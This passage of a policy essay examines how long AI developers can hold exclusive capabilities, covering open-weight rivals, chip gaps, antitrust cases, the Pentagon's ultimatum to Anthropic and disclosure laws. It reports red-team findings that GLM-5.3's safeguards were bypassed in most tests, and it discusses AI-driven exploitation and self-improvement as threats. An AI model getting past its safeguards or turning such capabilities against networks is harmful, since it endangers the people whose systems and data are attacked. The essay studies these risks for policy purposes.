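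The other routes remain at least partly open. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, whether or not their old employer sold the model. An internal model might be harder to steal because no customers or suppliers have access to it, but a thief who copied the weights would get all of its abilities. Published research will probably dwindle, since a company that hides a model has little reason to explain how the model was trained.

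When a company keeps a model private, its rivals continue their independent work with less guidance. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, every competitor knew that a model could be that good at finding flaws. If a company never announced its model, its rivals wouldn't even know that such a capability was possible.

A leader that keeps its model secret also gets far less feedback from outside users to train on. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull away from open ones by training on feedback from their own users.

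### Fewer chips

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Chinese companies have less money to spend, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

This has delayed followers but not stopped them. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index, against 150 for GPT-5. Matching an existing model seems to take far less computing power than being the first to reach its level.

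A shortage of chips limits how much a follower can use its model. Suppose a leader can search all of a country's important software for flaws in 30 days. A rival gets an equally good model 93 days later but has a tenth of the computing power, so its search takes 300 days and ends on day 393. In a contest that depends on the scale of use, a three-month lag between models can therefore become a lag of almost a year in results.

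Cheaper models make up for some of this. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Publishing a model also lets it run on chips its developer doesn't own. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once it published the weights, other organisations could run the model on their own machines. This helps a company that wants its model to spread, but it is less useful to a government that wants to search for flaws in secret, because the government would need chips it controls.

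### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model in late 2026. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But Epoch's data list some of Alibaba's leading models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through the company's own service.

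A developer that is behind gives up little by publishing its model weights and can win users from the leader. If it took the lead, publishing would give its advantage to every competitor. Open release therefore works as a check mainly while the developers who do it are behind, and a Chinese company that overtook Anthropic might well stop publishing. The Chinese government could also forbid publication if it judged a model too useful to rivals or too dangerous to China's own networks.

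Without the Chinese models, open-weight models would be a much slower check on closed ones. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have removed the American models but would not have stopped Chinese developers from publishing theirs.

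### Gains that a late rival cannot undo

An equally good open model ends a leader's advantage, but it does not reverse what the leader has already done. A company that wins customers because its model writes better software will lose many of them once a cheaper model is just as good. But an intelligence agency that has used an exclusive model to copy a rival's weapons plans will still have those plans after an open model catches up.

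Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and they used it to find software flaws for others to repair. A hostile company or state with such a model could have spent those months breaking into networks and installing backdoors that would still work after the owners patched the original flaws. The victims could later use an open model to look for intruders, but they could not recover stolen files.

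Open models are therefore a good check on power that the holder must keep renewing, such as market share. They protect much less against a seizure of political power, because a group that already controlled the army and the courts when a rival open model appeared could ban its use.

### What open release gives attackers

Attackers can use open-weight models as freely as anyone else. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the victim's computer.

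The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did little to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

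Better safeguards would give only limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer also cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Open release also helps defenders, especially those the leading companies left out. An Indian bank, for example, could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines to search its software for vulnerabilities.

The lag is too long for some and too short for others. Six months without a comparable model is a long time for that bank. Open-source maintainers have that same period to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool, and it has not been enough. By November, three months after GLM-5.3 came out, they had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

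## Antitrust, compelled access and disclosure law as checks

Rivals may need months to match a developer's best model, and the developer can decline to sell it during that time. In response, a court could order a sale, the government could demand the model for itself, or a legislature could require the developer to disclose what it has. But legislators and judges mostly developed these powers for products already on sale.

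### When American law makes a company deal with rivals

The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices unless it gains or keeps that monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. Courts rarely count refusing to deal with a competitor as anticompetitive.

In a few cases, US courts have found that a company broke antitrust law by refusing to deal with a competitor. The Otter Tail Power Company carried electricity over its lines for some customers but refused to do so for towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1973. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It would not even sell its rival lift tickets at full retail price. The Court upheld a jury verdict against the company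 because the jury could conclude that it had given up sales to harm its competitor.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) left little room for further cases. Congress had required Verizon to lease parts of its telephone network to competitors, and a customer argued that Verizon's poor service to them also broke the Sherman Act. The Court disagreed, partly because Verizon had offered these parts of its network to nobody until Congress forced it to, while Otter Tail and the Aspen company had withheld something they already sold to others. The justices also doubted that judges could set the price and terms of forced sharing and supervise it. The magazine Antitrust observed in 2012 that *Aspen Skiing* had been the key precedent in 1986, yet no justice defended it in *Trinko*.

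An American court would probably not order a developer to sell a model it has never sold, because such a model resembles Verizon's network. Mythos Preview was closer to the Otter Tail case, because Anthropic supplied it to some organisations and refused others. But an excluded security company would have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, even though OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, and to overcome Anthropic's argument that it restricted access for safety.

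The legal risk is greatest for a developer that sells a model to competitors for years and then cuts them off. This gives a developer a reason never to start selling a model that it may later want to keep to itself. Agreements between developers are also riskier than one developer's decision. The Court noted in *Trinko* that joint exclusion is more harmful to competition than one firm's refusal and easier to remedy, since a judge can order the group to admit the outsider. Developers that agreed on who could use their strongest models might therefore break the law even if each could have legally made the same choice alone.

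### The wider duty in Europe

EU law requires more of dominant companies, but it is also cautious about compelling access. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice set three conditions for such a claim, as summarised in Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*. The refusal of access must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company that wants it, the refusal must have no objective justification, and access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

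In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give makers of competing server software the technical information their products needed to work properly with Windows. A lower EU court upheld the order in 2007. It accepted that refusing to share such information could be illegal if the refusal threatened effective competition, even though some rivals were still in the market.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2025. The energy company Enel had an app for finding charging stations and wanted it to work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it over €102 million. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), Enel did not have to show that access was indispensable, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own business. It was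 enough that access would make Enel's app more attractive. A dominant company can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security. Otherwise it must do the necessary technical work within a reasonable time, and can charge for it where appropriate.

A model built only for its developer's own researchers would fall under *Bronner*, and a rival would struggle to show that the model was indispensable while several companies a few months behind were still winning customers. A model intended for outside customers might fall under the Android Auto test, which is easier to meet. Many models are hard to classify, because a developer may use a model internally for half a year and then sell it, or sell a filtered version and keep the original. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the developer had built such a model solely for itself. The Android Auto case concerned making an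 app work with a platform, and judges might not extend it to a demand for the platform itself. Even if they did, a developer could raise the security defence for any model that was good at hacking.

### The patents Bell had to share

The US government sued AT&T in January 1949. AT&T's Bell System provided most of the country's telephone service, made its own equipment and did its own research at Bell Labs. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost any applicant, and future patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

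*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so in an earlier version of the paper (2017), the researchers measured the effect by counting how often other companies cited Bell's patents. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with matched patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit.

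Until 1954, Bell's patents and the comparison patents were cited at nearly the same rate. Citations to Bell's patents rose above the others in 1955, after Bell had offered to license them, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, Bell's patents received 17% more citations than they otherwise would have, or about 1,000 additional citations. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose 32%, while those from large, old companies rose only about 6%. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but the close match before 1955 is fairly convincing evidence that the decree caused the rise.

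The decree did not increase innovation in telecommunications equipment, which was the main use for 42% of the patents. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A competitor could use the technology for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Access to a rival's AI model might likewise do little for a company that could not reach customers or get chips.

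The Justice Department originally wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense opposed this because it relied on Bell Labs for military research, and the secretary of defense wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". An AI developer that supplies intelligence agencies with an exclusive capability could gain similar protection from antitrust enforcement.

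### Patents, model weights and computing power

A patent publicly explains an invention, so a licence mainly gives legal permission to use it. Companies may still need help using the invention. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) studies the transistor, which AT&T began to license in 1952 while running symposia to teach other companies about it. The paper finds that both the licences and the teaching helped the technology spread.

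A company that receives a model's weights gets the finished capability without needing any teaching. A court can cancel a patent licence and punish anyone who keeps using the invention, but it can't retrieve copied weights. Forcing a company to share weights would therefore be a much more drastic remedy than the Bell decree, and it would be hard to justify for a model that can break into computer networks.

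A court could instead order the developer to sell access through its own servers. That would keep the weights private, but the court would have to decide what price was fair, how fast the service had to be and which requests the developer could block. The Supreme Court wanted to avoid this kind of supervision in *Trinko*.

Sharing computing power has another drawback, because a chip running a competitor's experiment can't also run its owner's, whereas any number of companies can use a patent at the same time. If a court made a developer give rivals a fifth of its chips, the order would help the rivals but slow the developer's own research. It might also discourage companies from building data centres.

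### The military's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. It also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

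The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. military over limits on the use of Claude. The military was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the military asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

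On 24 February Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

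The department never tested the Defense Production Act in court, and it is unclear whether the Act would have worked. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have cited its usage policy as one of those terms, and a developer could argue that it doesn't supply a model it has never sold. But the Commerce Department can override these exceptions, and the power to allocate services may reach further.

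Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designations in two courts because the department had relied on two laws (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, 23 days after the department made it. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

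Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Those alternatives made excluding Anthropic a credible punishment. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capability the military badly wanted, excluding it would have hurt the military too, and the government would have been more tempted to compel it. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, even though it had tried to ban the company.

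Compelled access of this kind would have given the military unrestricted use of Claude but given competitors, other countries and the public nothing, so it would not have ended a monopoly as Bell's licences did. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so the company could restrain the department only through the contract. If the government used the Act to override such a contract for an exclusive model, control over the model's use would pass from the company to the executive branch.

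There is a reasonable case for giving the government that control. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can also remove a president but not a chief executive. However, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on military AI that doesn't depend on the executive branch. The industry group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widened what can count as a supply-chain risk. Companies that depend on defence contracts may be less willing to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

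### Secrecy orders on inventions

The US government can also use the law to stop an invention from spreading. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it. The government may use the invention in the meantime, and the inventor can claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can go to prison for up to two years. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

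In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for a cipher device he had designed at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew it within two months, after public protest. A company that also wants to keep its discovery secret has less reason to protest.

The Act applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. A developer that wants to exploit a software flaw or an attack on encryption has no reason to apply for one, and pure mathematics is not patentable. The NSA's proposed rules for AI companies would give the government similar control over cryptography results without waiting for a patent application.

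### What developers must disclose about internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to publish one for a model that no outsider can use. They must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

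The law covers models that a company never releases, but only for catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company whose internal model had put it a year ahead of every competitor would not have to report that lead.

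New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws face some risk because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

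The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. Its introductory text excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to offering a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts a model that only does research, but a regulator might answer that the research is essential to the next product. An American company that used such a model only in California would have an even stronger argument for exemption.

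A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the code requires developers who follow it to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. This could reveal a period of internal use, but often only near its end, when the developer is about to release the model. They also find that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

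Regulators could probably apply existing laws to more internal uses of AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 American and European legal texts in early 2025, before SB 53 passed, and found that in most of them "deploying" a system could be read to include using it internally. A 2023 order by President Biden went further than SB 53 on reporting, using the Defense Production Act to make developers report the training of very large models, whether or not they planned to release them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

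Quarterly reports can also miss a short monopoly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. A developer that reports every 90 days would have only a 47% chance of filing a report during a period of that length. A duty to notify a regulator when internal use begins would avoid this problem.

### Slow remedies and short leads

The table compares how long some of these legal actions took.

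| Action | Began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit against AT&T | January 1949 | Free patent licences, January 1956 | 7 years |
| EU case against Microsoft | Complaint, December 1998 | Court upheld the order, September 2007 | Almost 9 years |
| Android Auto dispute | 2018 | Court of Justice ruling, February 2025 | More than 6 years |
| Anthropic's challenge in California | Designation, 3 March 2026 | Temporary block, 26 March; final ruling, 27 August | 23 days; almost 6 months |
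| Defense Department's ultimatum | 24 February 2026 | Deadline and federal ban, 27 February | 3 days |

Rivals have recently matched leading models within weeks or months, so an antitrust case begun when a developer gained a capability would usually end years after rivals caught up. The government can act within days, as it did again with the export controls in June, but it has used its fastest powers to restrict access or to seek access for itself.

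Competition authorities can sometimes move faster with interim orders. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about a month after widening an investigation to cover those terms. But Meta had already opened WhatsApp to other businesses, so the authority only had to preserve access that rivals had. An order to supply a model that no outsider had used would be much harder to justify before a full investigation.

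Antitrust law is better suited to a developer that stays ahead through several generations of models. A court could then look at years of conduct, such as exclusive contracts for chips or the purchase of promising rivals, and order the developer to change it. The order could open the market to competitors, but it would come too late to stop the developer from using an exclusive model to steal secrets or influence an election.

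## How defenders of the diffusion view reply

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has so far affected the economy much as other new technologies did. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he wrote that if AI became able to improve itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, but they dealt mainly with criminals and terrorists and did not discuss self-improvement. Their work still contains several replies to the worry about exclusive capabilities, and research on military innovation supplies another.

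### Leads that last only months

Nonproliferation policy tries to limit the spread of a dangerous capability. For nuclear weapons, this has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match frontier abilities "within months". They use this to argue against restricting AI, but it also implies that a company or state will rarely keep a capability to itself for long. The short gaps between open-weight and closed models in 2026 mostly support their view.

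A lead of months can be enough, however, if the holder has everything else ready. In *The AI Trilemma* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, the writer Sebastian Mallaby points out that the only atomic attacks in history took place during the American monopoly. The United States bombed Hiroshima 21 days after the Trinity test, and Japan announced its surrender nine days later. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, but the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, could not have reversed the outcome. In 1945 the American forces already had the bombers, a base within range and a specially trained unit. They had much less ready for a war against the Soviet Union, and four years was too short to prepare for one.

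Theft by computer also needs little preparation. The exploit developers RAND studied typically needed 22 days to build an exploit, so thieves facing a three-month lead would still have over two months to copy files.

The phrase "within months" also applies to each capability separately. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months, and its rivals match each one three months later. No capability stays exclusive for more than three months, but the company can always do something that nobody else can. This advantage may be small, since it consists only of what the newest model adds, but sometimes that is a lot, as it was with Mythos Preview in Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox.

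Thompson objects that leads may not stay short. He cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who gives AI a 60% chance of reaching the threshold of self-improvement by 2028. Forecasters outside the company disagree widely about a similar question. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimates a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts it above 50%.

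Even Erdil's figure seems too high for a government to count on leads staying short. But self-improvement would not automatically produce a long lead, because a rival three months behind might reach the same threshold three months later. The leader would have to use those months either to become so much faster that the rival could not catch up, or to stop the rival.

### Restriction and resilience

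Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. They call government action more "extraordinary" the more it targets harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued a few weeks after their essay, fits all three descriptions.

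Defenders of the diffusion view expect restrictions to grow. Export controls on chips do little to keep a dangerous ability from spreading if anyone can download a comparable model a few months later. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' movement between countries. A policy meant to keep dangerous power from people who might misuse it would give a great deal of that power to a few officials and companies. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan made a similar objection to many proposed defences against superintelligence.

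The Stimson Center adds that restrictions compete with resilience for money and attention. While the Trump administration was tightening control over Anthropic's models, it also proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American civilian networks.

Mallaby disputes the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck, because developers train frontier models on huge clusters of chips, which governments can see and regulate. He wants compulsory testing before release and an agreement with China, because he expects a Chinese developer to publish a model as capable as Mythos, which any criminal could then use. He is probably right that governments can watch the training of the largest models, but that wouldn't help them recover a model once its weights were public.

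Even if Kapoor and Narayanan's side won this debate and governments dropped every restriction, most exclusive capabilities would remain, because developers could still keep their models and discoveries private. Anthropic decided on its own to limit Mythos Preview to chosen organisations, and later to pause general releases.

Resilience is more likely to work against an exclusive holder, because some defences don't depend on knowing how the attack works. A hospital that keeps copies of its records offline can restore them after an attack through a flaw that nobody else knew about. The Stimson Center suggests software that monitors a network for unusual behaviour, which can reveal an intruder even when the flaw is unknown. But backups can't make stolen files secret again, and no monitoring would show that a foreign agency was decrypting recorded messages on its own computers.

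Resilience also has to diffuse through many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to test their systems with AI. Each would have to find money and staff and change how it works, and by their own account these obstacles slow AI adoption. They acknowledge that the American government has been bad at organising such efforts, which need legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. An exclusive holder only has to get its own staff to use the capability. This is a serious weakness in relying on resilience, but also a reason to start early.

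### Bug-finding tools that everyone had

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from older programs that search software for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or random inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program down each possible path. For years, both have found flaws on a scale no person could match.

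Attackers could download these tools as easily as anyone else, yet the tools became central to defence. Defenders paid for much of the tools' development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted to software that finds flaws better than humans can, without extraordinary intervention. They admit that the early internet was less secure, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites and search engines.

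Their explanation depends on defenders having the same tools as attackers. Suppose a new tool finds 100 flaws in a program, and the program's developer needs one month to fix them all and get the fixes to users.

| Who gets the tool first | How long an attacker can use some of the flaws |
|---|---|
| The developer, two months early | Not at all |
| Everyone, on the same day | Up to 1 month |
| An attacker, six months early | Up to 7 months |

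The history of fuzzers is therefore good evidence for giving defenders access quickly. For the same reason, it suggests that such a tool could do a lot of damage if only one party had it, unless that party reported what it found, as Anthropic has tried to do.

### New weapons and the organisations that use them

A company or state that holds a capability may also fail to turn it into power. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A force can change more easily if it defines its purpose broadly, spends money on experiments and is not set in old habits.

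| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High |

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies realised that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield and strike on its own. Later adopters needed more than money, since the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Even a cheap method can be hard to adopt. According to Albert Chavez's review of the book, older groups such as the Provisional IRA never took up suicide bombing, while al-Qaeda did.

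This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a better model to bring power by itself, and it fits Ding's account of how technology strengthens economies. Mallaby similarly expects internal politics, legal liability and shortages of computing power to slow any institution that tries to use a frontier model, so he doubts that a country can win just by having the best one on a developer's server.

The reply is weakest for capabilities that fit work an organisation already does. Chavez reports Horowitz's view that even rudimentary nuclear weapons are enormously powerful and that the organisational barriers to having them are low. The United States still faced some barriers after 1945, when it lacked trained assembly teams. But a signals intelligence agency that got a new way to break codes or find software flaws would already have people to collect messages, break into networks and write reports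 for ministers. Horowitz draws the same distinction within the armed forces. An algorithm that analyses drone footage does not threaten anyone's career, whereas replacing expensive manned aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the status of fighter pilots.

The difficulty of reorganising can also protect a monopolist. In Horowitz's theory, the innovations that demand the most organisational change give the first successful user the longest advantage, because rivals struggle to copy them. A government that spent two years learning to use an exclusive model might still be two years ahead in using it after losing its monopoly.

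Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could replace much of the organisation. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the strongest version of this idea. They argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy", though replacing part of the staff might be enough for some operations.

The theory is hard to test. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz never clearly defines organisational capacity, so readers may be tempted to treat a state's success as proof that it had enough. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, which suggests that a determined government can overcome a high cost. Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, but other scholars argue in an H-Diplo | ISSF exchange that size is a better measure. The theory is therefore a good reason to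 ask what a holder must change before it can use a capability, but a poor basis for predicting how long the change will take.

Horowitz expected AI with commercial uses to spread quickly between countries, and purely military AI to spread slowly and favour whoever had it first. The restricted models of 2026 don't fit this division well, because companies built them for a commercial market and then kept them from most customers.

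### Learning without users

Narayanan also argues that models have to learn much of what they need through deployment. In November 2025, he and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides use "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people at almost any task. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers will need a feedback loop with the real world to build such systems, which would limit the pace of development. If so, a company that hid its best model would eventually lose to one that deployed a slightly worse model widely.

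The table shows how far a developer could check different abilities without outside users.

| Ability | How a developer could check a result |
|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Attack a private copy of the software |
| Breaking encryption | Try to recover a key it chose itself |
| Proving theorems | Run a program that verifies each step |
| Predicting prices | Compare forecasts with later prices |
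| Persuading voters | Test messages on real people |
| Governing a country | No realistic private test |

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The paper presents this gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive progress, and the poor results of AI agents on whole research projects support this argument. But the gap also implies that a hidden model could be excellent at mathematics and hacking while mediocre at most other work. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws before it had any public users.

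A developer can also get feedback without releasing its best model. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) suggests paying people to let a company record their work, then training on the recordings. The recordings would show a model how people do a job, but not what happens when the model makes its own mistakes. A developer could more easily sell an older model and use what it learns from customers to train the hidden one. The feedback argument therefore works best against a company that sells no products, but the leading developers all sell some.

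The joint statement also contains the clearest agreement about secrecy. Its signatories disagree about whether AI can cause an intelligence explosion, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response. They want the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control. A footnote quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

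Narayanan kept this exception in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is plausible, but a milestone could shift power between companies or states while leaving most jobs alone. The agreement about secrecy concerns rapid progress in general, so it would not cover a single withheld attack on encryption, even one that let a government read another's messages.

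### Causing harm and holding power

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

The same concession applies to only part of what it takes to seize power. A group with access to the electricity network can black out a capital city, but to govern the city it would still need the people any coup depends on. Organisational obstacles therefore protect people much better against a new ruler than against disruption.

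Extortion falls in between. A state that could shut down another's power grid might demand a concession without having to govern anyone. But a secret software flaw makes a poor threat, because the holder has to reveal something to be believed, and the victim may then find the flaw and repair it. By contrast, the United States could demonstrate an atomic bomb without making the next one useless. A model that keeps finding new flaws would partly solve this problem for an extortionist, who could reveal one as proof and still have others.

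A government or company can also gain on its rivals by stealing their secrets or quietly sabotaging their research, without threatening or ruling anybody. Slow adoption does not protect the rivals, and an attacker with a frontier AI capability has the advantage for as long as defenders lack the same tool. A government with such a capability may have conflicting incentives about resilience, because an agency such as the NSA can no longer use a flaw abroad once it has helped to repair it at home.
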